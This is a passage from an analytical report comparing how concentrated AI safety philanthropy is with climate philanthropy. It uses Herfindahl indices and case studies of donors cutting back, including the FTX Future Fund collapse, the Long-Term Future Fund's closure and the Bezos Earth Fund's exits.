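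Several smaller figures are targets that the organisations may miss. Longview has taken down the page with its $200 million target and now predicts only that 2026 will be "substantially bigger" than 2025. Macroscopic's $100 million is a maximum that also covers animal welfare and work on democracy. Astralis planned to "mobilise" $100 million in 2026 and to grant $100 million in 2027, so some of the first sum may be money raised but not yet granted. Manifund's table gives $40 million for the Tactical Opportunities Fund, while its own database estimates $25 million. Such plans can also fall through. Jed McCaleb's Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money seems never to have arrived, and the fund's website no longer mentions it.

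The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes every recommendation, but even its 2025 total of $34.33 million overstates what it gave unconditionally to AI safety. About $9.7 million depended on grantees raising matching gifts. At least $2.9 million went to biosecurity and fertility work, and the recommendations also include a longevity project.

Double counting is a minor problem. BlueDot's $11 million probably includes money that Coefficient had already counted when it funded BlueDot. The Tactical Opportunities Fund made $2.8 million of grants through Manifund in the first ten months of 2026. About half of the Transformative AI Fund's $4 million is the old Long-Term Future Fund's contribution to Lightcone Commons. These overlaps total about $16 million, less than 1 per cent of the expected giving. There may be others that outsiders cannot see, because two advisers can each claim to have directed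 the same gift. For instance, Coefficient sometimes refers donors to Longview's funds.

The table also leaves out some donors. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, made $7.1 million of grants in 2025. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports just over $1 million. Including these grants would barely change the total, but using a broader definition of AI safety might. *Ten Foundations, $500 Million, One Pooled Fund* (Cummings, 2026) describes Humanity AI, a coalition of ten large American foundations that has promised $500 million over five years to make AI serve people and communities. Counting all of it would add ten established donors and $100 million a year. However, most of the coalition's aim is broader than preventing severe harm, and its first round of grants came to only $18 million.

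### Money from AI companies' staff and founders

The largest forecast in the field comes from Alexander Berger, who expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes, according to an interview in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) points out that the forecast assumed both Anthropic and OpenAI would list their shares. Anthropic had done so by late November, according to *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026).

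A listing makes it easier for staff to sell shares, but grantees receive money only after somebody sells and donates. Very little of this wealth is visible in AI safety grants so far. In 2025, Coefficient more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures. Some of those donors may work at AI companies, but Coefficient does not publish a breakdown. Longview does not name the people it advises. The OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth also comes from AI, is already in the table.

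Part of the delay is in choosing grants. According to the May recruiting post, dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, through both gifts and investments, but there are too few advisers to find and vet projects. Hiring one fewer grantmaker, according to the post, usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. Scott Alexander, a writer who has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted this in the comments and named five established groups that he thought could each use another $10 million. Because the post is a job advert, it may overstate the shortage of staff, but even on Alexander's view the money had not yet reached those groups. A cautious count of 2026 giving would therefore add nothing for AI company staff beyond what the organisations in the table already report.

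### The change since 2024

In 2024, Coefficient committed $168 million, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed $41 million, Longview less than $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund $5–6 million. Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for the field, and grantees it was willing to fund often got about 80 per cent of their income from it, by one grant evaluator's informal estimate.

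Five organisations besides Coefficient expect to give more than $60 million each in 2026, and none of them is known to have given that much in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation and Beckers have also brought in money that does not depend on Moskovitz or Tallinn. But Coefficient has grown sixfold over the same two years, so the others together have had to grow sixfold to keep their share.

The grantees' budgets show less sign of change. FAR.AI's 2025 funding was more concentrated than the old 80 per cent, and Resolution started in 2026 with Coefficient as its only funder. Coefficient reported in 2025 that many of its top grantees wanted to get less than half their money from any single source. In a comment on the May recruiting post, a Coefficient employee said one reason good groups could still be short of funds was that they were trying to diversify, and money from other donors was scarcer than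 Coefficient's.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund had been an obvious place for such groups to look for money that was not Moskovitz's. In its 2026 main round, however, 46% of the money it recommended was his.

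## Calculating concentration in the same way for both causes

Based on funders' plans for 2026, AI safety philanthropy is about as concentrated as a cause with three equal donors. Climate philanthropy is about as concentrated as a cause with at least six, and probably more than ten. The AI figure comes from Manifund's table of organisations, adjusted for a donor who gives through several of them. The climate figure is a lower limit based on the largest donor's share, checked against an older list of American foundations.

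### Top share, Herfindahl index and effective number

The top share is limited because it doesn't measure how the rest of the money is divided among donors. If one donor gives half the money, the top share is 50% whether the other half comes from one equally large donor or from five hundred small ones.

The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how far a few companies dominate a market, includes every donor. To calculate it, square each donor's share of the total and add up the squares:

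H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring gives large donors most of the weight. H is 1 for a single donor and 1/n for n donors who give equal amounts. The effective number of donors is 1/H, the number of equal donors that would produce the same H. Here is the calculation for a cause with three donors:

| Donor | Gift | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 million | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| B | $3 million | 0.3 | 0.09 |
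| C | $1 million | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Total | $10 million | 1.0 | H = 0.46 |

The effective number is 1 ÷ 0.46, or about 2.2. Replacing C with ten people giving $100,000 each would increase the number of donors from three to twelve, but the effective number would still be about 2.2. The effective number would change much more if two large donors turned out to be the same person, because merging two donors raises H by twice the product of their shares. If A and B were one family, H would rise by 2 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.36, to 0.82, and the effective number would fall to 1.2.

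### AI safety

Manifund's table has 2025 figures for eight organisations, totalling $566 million. Coefficient Giving's share was 72 per cent, which contributes 0.52 to H. The other seven together contribute only 0.02, so H is 0.54 and the effective number is 1.8. Coefficient Giving's own, narrower figure of $351 million for the year gives similar results, with a share of 69 per cent, an H of 0.50 and an effective number of 2.0.

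The table below repeats the calculation under different assumptions. All the 2026 rows except the one marked "by organisation" count Moskovitz's gifts through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons together with Coefficient's money.

| Assumption | Largest donor's share | H | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, by organisation | 72% | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| 2025, if a fifth of Coefficient's AI money came from many small donors | 58% | 0.35 | 2.8 |
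| 2026 plans, by organisation | 54% | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| 2026 plans, with Moskovitz's other gifts | 56% | 0.35 | 2.9 |
| 2026, if only $850 million of Coefficient's $1 billion is for AI | 52% | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| 2026, counting only the $527 million of Coefficient's grants that outsiders can identify | 41% | 0.23 | 4.3 |
| 2026, if the OpenAI Foundation gives nothing | 65% | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| 2026, if several other funders also miss their targets | 76% | 0.59 | 1.7 |

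It makes little difference whether we add Moskovitz's other gifts or whether the $1 billion includes biosecurity. The $527 million figure is too low because it covers only part of a year for Coefficient, while everyone else's figures cover a full year. Even with that figure, the effective number is only 4.3.

The other funders' plans matter more. The last row shows what happens if the OpenAI Foundation gives nothing, Longview and Macroscopic only repeat their 2025 giving, and Astralis stops at $60 million, roughly what it said it had mobilised by August. If Coefficient still reached $1 billion, AI safety would be slightly more concentrated than in 2025. The apparent improvement from 1.8 to about 3 therefore depends on money that other funders have only announced or hoped for.

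The original donors of $494 million of the 2026 money have not been published. If many small donors gave it, the effective number of donors would be 3.0. If one unknown person gave all of it, the number would be 2.5. It would be much lower only if Moskovitz and Tuna gave much of the money. If they gave all of it, the number would be 1.4, but that is not possible because no single donor dominates Astralis.

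The biggest uncertainty for 2025 is how much of Coefficient's AI money came from other donors. The table uses about a fifth, the average across all of Coefficient's causes. In the extreme and unlikely case that all of the roughly $200 million from other donors went to AI and came from many small givers, the couple's share would be 37 per cent and the effective number 6.4.

ClimateWorks spreads multi-year grants over their terms. Doing the same with Coefficient's grants to Redwood Research and Epoch AI would lower the couple's 2026 share by about two percentage points. Other long grants could lower it further, but only a very large change would affect the comparison with climate philanthropy.

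### American climate foundations from 2011 to 2015

The best list of climate grants for calculating concentration directly is about a decade old. *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years* (Nisbet, 2018) lists 2,502 grants, totaling $556.7 million over five years, that 19 foundations made for climate and energy work in the United States. The last column shows which foundations belonged to Design to Win, an alliance that used a 2007 report to coordinate its climate giving.

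| Foundation | Amount ($ million) | Share | Years with data, if not all five | Design to Win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Foundation | 95.8 | 17.2% | | yes |
| Hewlett | 70.2 | 12.6% | | yes |
| Kresge | 69.5 | 12.5% | | yes |
| MacArthur | 53.3 | 9.6% | | |
| Doris Duke | 42.0 | 7.6% | | yes |
| Rockefeller Brothers | 28.3 | 5.1% | | |
| Schmidt Family | 28.2 | 5.1% | 2011–2014 | |
| Skoll Global Threats | 26.4 | 4.7% | 2011–2014 | |
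| Bloomberg | 23.7 | 4.3% | 2012–2013 | |
| Packard | 23.5 | 4.2% | | yes |
| ClimateWorks | 18.4 | 3.3% | 2011 and 2015 | yes |
| Surdna | 16.2 | 2.9% | | |
| Heinz | 15.0 | 2.7% | | |
| McKnight | 14.4 | 2.6% | | yes |
| Moore | 9.3 | 1.7% | | |
| Park | 8.2 | 1.5% | | |
| Oak | 7.2 | 1.3% | | yes |
| Wallace Global | 3.8 | 0.7% | 2011, 2013 and possibly 2012 | |
| Ford | 3.3 | 0.6% | | |

The four largest gave 52 per cent of the money. H is 0.09 and the effective number is 11.

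These figures are out of date and come from foundations that Nisbet selected partly for their record and distinctive approaches and partly because their grants were public. The Sea Change Foundation, another member of the alliance, is missing because it did not publish enough information.

A selected list like this probably makes giving look more concentrated than it was. The ten largest foundations in Nisbet's table gave 83 per cent of its total. *Climate Change and Clean Energy Philanthropy* (Kavate and Harris, 2021) found that the top ten accounted for only half of American climate funding in the years before the report. Adding a missing foundation to Nisbet's table would lower H unless that foundation had given more than about $112 million over the five years, more than any foundation on the list gave.

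The gaps in the data have little effect. If the five foundations with missing years gave at the same yearly rate in those years, the effective number is 12. Some of the money was not for cutting emissions, especially at Doris Duke, which spent $23 million on protecting wildlife and biodiversity. Leaving Duke out gives an effective number of 10. Five-year totals even out large grants that fall in a single year, so one year's giving might look more concentrated than the whole period.

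A more serious problem is that the table counts two regrantors, the Energy Foundation and ClimateWorks, as donors. Leaving them out gives an effective number of 10.5, but also drops $114 million that they received from other donors. In the worst case, Hewlett supplied all of that money in addition to its own grants, which would make its share 33 per cent and the effective number 6.5. Hewlett cannot have been the only source, since Packard and MacArthur also funded the Energy Foundation. But even this case is less concentrated than any of the AI cases except the extreme one for 2025, which is about the same.

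### Climate philanthropy today

The top share sets an upper limit on H, even without a list of today's donors. Each donor's share squared is at most that share times the top share. Since the shares add up to 1, the sum of their squares, H, cannot be more than the top share. If the top share is 10 per cent, H is at most 0.10 and the effective number is at least 10.

The largest donor supplies an estimated 2 to 9 per cent of all private climate giving, which implies at least 50 effective donors if the share is 2 per cent and at least 11 if it is 9 per cent. The largest donor's share of foundation giving is 5 to 17 per cent, which implies at least 20 effective donors if the share is 5 per cent and at least 6 if it is 17 per cent. The foundation range is fairer to compare with AI safety.

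A separate count supports the 17 per cent figure. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Charitable giving to fight climate change now tops at least $7.5 billion* put the Bezos Earth Fund's 2021 giving at $519.2 million and all foundation giving at $3.1 billion. Both amounts are lower than those used in the earlier estimate, but the share is almost the same.

Six is a cautious minimum for the effective number of donors, because the number would be that low only if about six donors each gave a sixth of the money. If MacKenzie Scott gives a sixth and nobody else gives more than half as much as Scott, the minimum rises to 10. That condition is plausible but not certain, because several large foundations publish no figure. For the United States, if ten foundations supply half the money, H is at least 0.025, so the effective number is at most 40.

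The same reasoning gives a maximum effective number of donors for AI safety, because H cannot be less than the square of the top share. With 56 per cent coming from Moskovitz and Tuna, the effective number cannot exceed 3.2, however many donors share the rest. For it to reach six, the couple's share would have to fall to 41 per cent or less, and the remaining money would have to come from many very small donors.

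### Donors who act alike

H treats donors as independent even if they make the same decisions. The eight Design to Win members in Nisbet's table gave 61 per cent of the money. Counting them as one donor raises H from 0.09 to 0.40 and lowers the effective number from 11 to 2.5, which is below the main estimate for AI safety in 2026. The true figure is between 2.5 and 11, since the members shared a plan but did not always follow it. Kresge, for example, gave $11.4 million for local adaptation, which the alliance had largely left out of its strategy.

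Donors can also change their giving together without an agreement. *Jeff Bezos’ $10-billion climate pledge is falling dangerously behind* describes donors avoiding environmental justice and the phasing out of fossil fuels so as not to clash with the Trump administration. If n equal donors' yearly changes in giving all have the same correlation r with one another, the total is only as steady as it would be with n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent donors. For example, ten donors with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8, independent donors. Estimating the real correlation would require years of figures for each donor, and many climate donors do not publish them.

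### Concentration within a subfield or country

An index for a whole cause is an average, and may be badly wrong for a particular group seeking money. In AI safety, it can make the choice of funders look narrower than it is. A group that Moskovitz and Tuna will not support has to look to the other $818 million planned for 2026. That money has an effective number of 5.2, and 31 per cent of it comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the largest source. However, the foundation has no application process for AI safety grants. Leaving it out reduces the pool to $568 million, with an effective number of 5.0.

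Climate philanthropy has many donors, but in some subfields one donor supplies most of the money. In Nisbet's data, the Energy Foundation supplied $14.5 million of the nearly $16 million for public education about renewable energy, or about 90 per cent. Kresge supplied $12.9 million of the $18.7 million for carbon-neutral cities and greener regional economies, and MacArthur supplied more than half of the money for defending federal limits on power plant emissions.

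Some countries receive so little that a single grant could dominate the total. Known foundation giving for transport in Latin America outside Brazil averaged $500,000 a year from 2019 to 2023, according to Esmaeili and colleagues. The ClimateWorks grant for road transport in Mexico is larger, at $750,000 a year. Industry in Brazil received about $200,000 a year and transport in Indonesia about $100,000. Menon and Dooley report that more than 70 per cent of the foundation money directed to a single country or region in 2024 went to the United States and Europe. The concentration figure for the whole cause therefore mostly reflects who funds work there.

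Single organisations can be just as dependent on a few donors. The Science Based Targets initiative checks whether companies' plans for cutting emissions are in line with the Paris agreement. Weston's *Jeff Bezos fund ends support for climate group* reports that the initiative got 61 per cent of its funding in one year from the Bezos Earth Fund and the IKEA Foundation. Its effective number of donors that year was therefore at most 5.4. The Earth Fund has since stopped its support.

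## Testing what happens when a large donor leaves

If Moskovitz and Tuna stopped giving, AI safety philanthropy would lose more than half of the money funders plan to give in 2026. Climate philanthropy would probably lose no more than about a sixth of its foundation money if any one donor left. But a stock market crash or a hostile government can make many donors cut back at once, so a cause with dozens of donors may still be fragile. The test therefore has two steps: calculate how much money would remain without the largest donor, then account for donors whose giving rises and falls together.

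### Removing the largest donor

| Case | Total | Largest donor | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, 2025 | $566 million | Coefficient Giving, $409 million | $157 million (28%) |
| AI safety, 2026 plans | $1.85 billion | Moskovitz and Tuna, $1.03 billion | $818 million (44%) |
| AI safety, 2026, if several other funders miss their targets | $1.35 billion | Moskovitz and Tuna, $1.03 billion | $318 million (24%) |
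| Climate foundations | $6 billion | MacKenzie Scott, $1 billion | $5 billion (83%) |

The first row treats all of Coefficient's money as the couple's. The climate row uses a high estimate of Scott's share, so it probably exaggerates the loss.

To fill the gap in 2025, the other AI safety funders would have had to give 3.6 times as much as they did. In 2026 they would have to give 2.3 times as much as they plan. The remaining climate donors would need to give only 1.2 times as much, and foundations' climate giving grew by more than that in 2024 alone.

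In dollars, the result for 2026 looks less bleak, because the $818 million that other funders plan to give is more than the whole field received in 2025. If they give only $318 million, the field's funding would probably fall to between its 2024 and 2025 levels. That would still hurt grantees, who have hired people based on the larger sums.

Some large donors intend to leave eventually. Good Ventures is working towards a "spend-down" rate of giving, which means using up its money instead of preserving an endowment. Moskovitz and Tuna expect to give away nearly everything in their lifetimes. Bezos's climate pledge runs only to 2030.

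### Allowing for donors who move together

Suppose each donor's giving varies from year to year by s, measured as a standard deviation (the typical size of a swing around the average). Suppose also that any two donors have a correlation of r, which is 0 if they vary independently and 1 if they always rise and fall in step. The cause's total then varies by:

s × √(H + r(1 − H))

The formula adds each donor's squared share and, for each pair of donors, the product of their shares multiplied by r. The squared shares sum to H, the Herfindahl index. Since all the shares add up to 1, the products sum to 1 − H when each pair is counted twice.

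The table uses s = 30 per cent for every donor. The H of 0.54 comes from AI safety funders in 2025, and the H of 0.09 from American climate foundations in 2011–2015.

| Correlation between donors | AI safety (H = 0.54) | Climate (H = 0.09) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 9% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 18% |
| 0.6 | 27% | 24% |

If donors act independently, the AI total varies more than twice as much as the climate total. If the correlation between donors is 0.6, the two totals vary by almost the same amount. Having many donors smooths out only the changes they don't share, so at this correlation even an unlimited number of tiny donors would leave the total varying by 23 per cent.

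Correlation between donors matters less for AI safety because total funding depends mostly on one donor. Someone who wants steadier climate funding should therefore look for donors who respond to different events, whereas almost any large new donor would make AI safety funding steadier.

The correlation between donors' giving may also differ between the causes. If AI safety donors gave independently and climate donors' giving had a correlation of about 0.5, the two totals would be equally unsteady.

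The 30 per cent figure is an illustration, and some donors' giving varies far more. The Bezos Earth Fund's giving fell by more than two thirds between 2021 and 2025. If a cause's largest donor is also its most erratic, the formula makes the total look steadier than it is. The formula also describes ordinary swings, not permanent departures, so the first step is still necessary.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

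For most of 2022, AI safety seemed to have gained a second very large donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the main donor to the FTX Future Fund, which launched in February. It planned to give between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, and by September it had awarded $160 million, according to Fortune (2022). That is almost as much as Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2024, though the Future Fund also supported other causes, including a $10 million grant to a startup working on a universal COVID vaccine.

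Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* that the fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022. They warned that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers, and some researchers who had already received grants tried to repay the money before anyone could order them to, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report. University projects had received more than $13 million, and at least 20 researchers had grants of over $100,000 each.

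Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit that runs the online forum LessWrong and a conference campus in Berkeley, returned about half of what the Future Fund had given it. It spent another 15 per cent on legal fees, according to its fundraising appeal, *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, which left it with about a third of the money. FTX had encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively. The group bought a hotel for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million renovating it, although none of FTX's money went directly to the campus. A test that only set the donor's future gifts to zero would have understated this loss.

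Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited grantees who had lost funding to apply for help. It recommended $753,162 for individuals who needed to change their career plans, and made separate grants to organisations. But it also paused most new commitments in AI, biosecurity and community building, and warned that it would have to be more selective. It had many more projects to consider, and its available money had shrunk, partly because Meta's share price had fallen.

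Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz both lost money in 2022, although their fortunes came from sources that might have seemed independent (cryptocurrency and Facebook, respectively). Moskovitz, the largest remaining donor, had less to give just as Bankman-Fried's funding disappeared.

### Good Ventures' withdrawal from some areas

In 2024, Good Ventures stopped funding a few areas that made up less than 5 per cent of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10 per cent of any one programme. Even if the foundation had supplied 70 per cent of AI safety money, this decision would have cut the field's funding by less than 7 per cent. The foundation planned to keep increasing its total giving.

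Good Ventures explained that its leaders lacked the time and energy to engage with so many causes. It acknowledged that it was very likely leaving significant opportunities unfunded and hoped other donors would fund some of them. The foundation, rather than Open Philanthropy's staff, made the decision.

Although the donor's cut was small, some grantees lost all of its support. According to the appeal, Good Ventures would no longer accept recommendations to fund Lightcone, even though most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff thought LessWrong was worth funding. The withdrawal had begun earlier. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* (2023) records $2.96 million over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for work other than LessWrong and new projects.

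Lightcone's third large funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, could not fill the gap. About half of its evaluators usually had to abstain from judging Lightcone because of friendships with its staff. FTX's collapse had also reduced what Tallinn would give. He and the company that runs the fund's grant process had provided $1.7 million towards Lightcone's settlement with the FTX estate. In return, he would pay only half of any future grants recommended to Lightcone until he had withheld $1.29 million.

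Lightcone roughly estimates that these changes left it with a sixth of its 2022 funding from the three donors. Its annual budget fell from $8 million to $3 million. The cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb each gave $1 million in 2023, and smaller donors also helped. The campus earned about $1.8 million in 2024, compared with a forecast of $1 million. Lightcone published these figures in an appeal for money, so it had an incentive to stress hardship, but Open Philanthropy's grant record is consistent with its account.

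Other AI safety groups that Good Ventures would not fund also had fewer funding options. An evaluator in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round estimated that such groups could get only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money and had to meet a standard 1.5 to 3 times as high. The fund responded by distributing over $19 million, above its original target of $5–15 million, but the evaluator thought many gaps remained.

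Some help came from donors outside the field's usual circle. In a discussion called *Has your organisation lost funding*, a contributor said McCaleb's Navigation Fund had agreed to support insect welfare work at the research group Rethink Priorities through 2026. The group had found some money for its work on whether digital minds could have feelings, but no long-term commitment. By October 2025, Good Ventures was again willing to consider digital minds, as well as a wider range of conservative work on AI policy. A grantee that closed its digital minds project in 2024 may have needed less than two years of alternative funding to keep it going.

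### The Long-Term Future Fund's decline and closure

The Long-Term Future Fund, which pooled donations to make small grants, gave $5–6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025. The number of grants fell from 100–200 a year to 20. In August 2026, the fund's managers announced they were closing it.

The fund still had about $3.7 million, enough for three years at its 2025 pace, so a lack of donations does not explain the closure. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's lead manager wrote that the team had other work that seemed more valuable, including the new Lightcone Commons platform. Grants to individuals, companies and policy projects had also created legal and reputational risks for the charity that housed the fund. The need for the fund was less pressing than in 2017, because other grantmakers had since set up large programmes.

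The managers set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and other long-term projects. The remaining $0.9 million went to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. They passed applications to Lightcone Commons if the applicants had agreed to share them, so most did not have to start again.

Losing a fund of this size would barely change the result of the test's first step, since its 2025 grants were about 0.2 per cent of the field's total. The fund mattered more to people starting out. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* reports more than 820 grants since 2017, many of which were the first money a person or project received. The new fund also aims to make small grants, but it had not published any by 1 November 2026.

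BlueDot Impact has filled much of the gap. By the same date it had given $9.15 million in small grants, according to Manifund, more than the Long-Term Future Fund gave in a typical year at its height. But Coefficient helps fund BlueDot, so this replacement funding depends partly on the field's largest donor.

Small donors have also lost ways to give. Longview is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. Giving What We Can, which recommends funds to the public, will not apply its old assessment of the Long-Term Future Fund to the new one, because the team and scope have changed. The AI Safety Fund announced no new grants in the first ten months of 2026 and appears to be winding down, despite having many backers.

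### Climate donors who cut back

The Bezos Earth Fund led the American ranking in 2021 and gave much less in later years, but foundations' total climate giving kept growing, at least until 2024. The fund's spending dropped to $183 million in 2025 before recovering to at least $400 million in 2026.

Elgin and Alexander report in *Jeff Bezos’ $10-billion climate pledge is falling dangerously behind* that two other large donors have pulled back. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, run by Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and his wife Priscilla Chan, is winding down its climate portfolio. Gates's Breakthrough Energy has cut staff, reduced advocacy work and halted some investments. It is unclear how much grant money either decision has removed.

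The effects on a project can be severe even if the cause as a whole keeps growing. Early on, the Earth Fund committed more than $37 million to help electrify every American school bus by 2030. The plan relied on federal incentives, which the government has since delayed or halted. The fund's later grants for this work totalled only $6 million, and electric buses are barely more than 1 per cent of the fleet. "Philanthropy's job is not to fill in when the government disappears," the fund's chief executive, Tom Taylor, told a conference in March 2026.

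Founders Pledge responded to one of Breakthrough's cuts by helping to launch a new organisation, the Innovation Initiative. It provided the main funding, $3.5 million, according to a press report that Founders Pledge quotes. The Founders Pledge climate fund planned to spend at least $40 million in 2026. A fund of that size can rescue particular projects but could not replace a donor who gives hundreds of millions.

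### Climate donors who gave more

Michael Bloomberg announced $590 million of environmental commitments in June 2026, according to SEJ's *An Influx of Climate Cash* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times article. About $285 million is for speeding up the shift from fossil fuels to renewable energy, and the rest is for ocean conservation and reducing air pollution. If Bloomberg pays the $285 million over five years, that is $57 million a year.

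Scott's gifts made a larger difference in 2025, when they totaled over $1 billion. That was more than five times the Earth Fund's spending that year and a large increase on Scott's earlier environmental giving. Sergey Brin and Steve Ballmer have also been giving more.

New donations do not necessarily go to the groups that lost funding. Devex's *Why 2026 is a pivot year for climate investors* reports that Scott's giving to organisations working in low- and middle-income countries, across all causes, rose from $94 million in 2024 to $1.2 billion in 2025, but an American policy group that had relied on Breakthrough may have received none of it.

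### Whether climate giving fell in 2025

ClimateWorks believes climate giving held steady or rose in 2025. Menon and Dooley base this on early survey and interview data, and Mountford drew the same conclusion in her conversation with the Packard Foundation's president.

Other observers are gloomier. Randall Kempner of the Climate Philanthropy Catalyst Coalition thinks giving may be in decline, and the New York Times article describes many well-known philanthropists backing away. World Benchmarking Alliance's *2025 annual report* cites shrinking philanthropic resources, cuts in government aid and the timing of the alliance's own expansion as reasons why 49 staff had to leave. The alliance assesses large companies, and its work covers much more than climate, so its job losses are weak evidence about climate giving.

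ClimateWorks is probably right about the total, because it has information from many funders, whereas Kempner offered a tentative impression. The known amounts also support its conclusion. The Earth Fund spent about $180 million less in 2025 than its yearly average since the pledge, and Scott's increase could easily have offset that. The Chan Zuckerberg and Breakthrough cuts would have to be very large to reverse the result.

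If ClimateWorks counts Scott as an individual, foundation giving could have fallen even though the total did not. ClimateWorks also counts payments rather than commitments, so a drop in new multi-year grants in 2025 would appear mostly in 2026 or later.

### The Science Based Targets initiative

The Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' plans for cutting emissions, had many possible donors. Two of them, the Bezos Earth Fund and the IKEA Foundation, supplied 61 per cent of its funding in 2024, according to *Jeff Bezos’ Earth Fund Cuts Off a Key Nonprofit*, a Guardian article republished by Mother Jones. The Earth Fund did not renew its three-year, $18 million grant when it ended that December.

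Both sides said the grant had reached the end of its term. The Earth Fund added that the initiative had not asked for more money and that the fund had not decided whether to support it in future. Some people close to the initiative suspected a political motive. Doreen Stabinsky, a member of its technical council, accused Bezos of "bowing down to Trump". Peter Riggs, who directs a non-profit called Pivot Point, thought the fund might also have been unwilling to endorse the initiative's standard because it was hard to meet.

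The fund's influence was already in dispute. In April 2024 the initiative announced it would let companies use carbon offsets, which are payments for emission cuts elsewhere, to cover their indirect emissions. Staff were furious that nobody had consulted them, and warned that the change could help companies exaggerate their progress. Some believed the Earth Fund had influenced the decision.

It is hard to tell which explanation for the grant's end is correct. The three-year grant, made in 2021, finished on the agreed date in 2024 and could have done so under any president. But the fund could have offered to renew it, and the public statements don't rule out politics as a reason it didn't.

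The initiative survived. It charges companies to check their targets, and the IKEA Foundation had committed $18 million until 2026, according to ESG Post's *Bezos Earth Fund ends funding for Science Based Targets Initiative*. Open Charities' *Science Based Targets Initiative* shows income of £22.2 million, spending of £9.9 million and assets of £12.6 million in accounts to December 2024. Those assets would have covered about 15 months of spending at that rate, if the charity could use all of them.

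Demand for SBTi's services also kept growing. Corporate target-setting rose 40% in the year after the grant ended, according to SBTi's *Corporate climate target-setting up 40% in 2025*. That probably brought in more fees, but it does not show whether they replaced the lost $6 million a year.

The next difficulty may come when the IKEA Foundation's commitment ends. Trellis' *6 things to know about SBTi’s new strategic plan* reports that the initiative's plan for 2026–2030, published in May 2026, adds advisory services and explores new sources of income, including subscriptions. More fee income would make the initiative less dependent on donors but more dependent on the companies whose plans it judges.

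This problem would not have shown up in any concentration figure for the whole climate cause, because the Earth Fund's average payment to the initiative was a thousandth of what foundations gave in 2024.

### Political pressure on climate donors

US politics is the clearest example of a shock that affects many climate donors at once. Since returning to office, President Trump has repeatedly threatened to revoke the tax-exempt status of non-profits he dislikes. He has also vowed to block funding for groups his administration considers harmful to the national interest, and to investigate the progressive philanthropist George Soros. Kempner said that "the bark has been bigger than the bite thus far", but that donors were afraid.

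Government threats alone have led some donors to avoid environmental justice and fossil fuel work. An American foundation could lose its tax exemption, and a billionaire whose company needs government contracts or approvals may have more to lose. European funders such as the IKEA Foundation are less exposed, though their American grantees may not be.

Donors have so far moved in different directions since the shock. Bezos, Zuckerberg and Gates cut back, while Scott and Bloomberg made large new gifts or commitments. Some of the cuts may also have been unrelated to Trump. The Earth Fund changed its chief executive in 2025, and its officials say they take time to study an area before spending. The correlation between large climate donors may therefore be well below 1, but a couple of years of incomplete figures are not enough to estimate it.

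Government cuts can make the same shock worse for grantees. If officials withdraw public money while frightened donors give less, a project may lose two sources of income that looked independent.

### AI wealth as a common shock

The wealth of AI safety donors depends partly on the value of AI companies. Anthropic named Tallinn, Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic) among the investors in its first large funding round, in 2021. It announced that Bankman-Fried led the next round and that Tallinn and the center also took part.

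| Donor | Known link to an AI company | Expected AI safety giving in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna | Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's 2021 round | $1,034 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Owns a large stake in OpenAI | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | Invested in both Anthropic rounds under its earlier name | up to $100 million |
| Jaan Tallinn | Led Anthropic's 2021 round and joined the next | $44 million |
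| Eric and Wendy Schmidt | Eric Schmidt invested in Anthropic's 2021 round | $20 million |

Together, these donors account for about 78 per cent of the giving planned for 2026, though not necessarily all of that money comes from AI shares. The announcements about Anthropic are several years old and do not show how much each person invested, and some of the investors may have sold their shares. Moskovitz also has wealth from Facebook and Asana. The OpenAI Foundation is probably the most exposed, because its main known asset is a stake in one company.

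The true exposure could also be higher than the table shows. Some of the unnamed donors whom Longview and Coefficient advise may work at AI companies. Even Astralis, which refuses such money, may have donors who own AI shares as ordinary investors.

Expected wealth can affect giving before anyone sells a share. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* cites an estimate that AI fortunes could add $37–100 billion a year to philanthropy. It also reports that Coefficient raised its 2026 funding for GiveWell's recommended charities from $175 million to $1 billion, mainly because it expects Good Ventures and other donors to give more later. That money is for global health, but the new fund argues for a similar surge in AI safety. If donors spend early because they expect AI wealth, a fall in AI share prices could leave them with less to give and less confident that others will take over.

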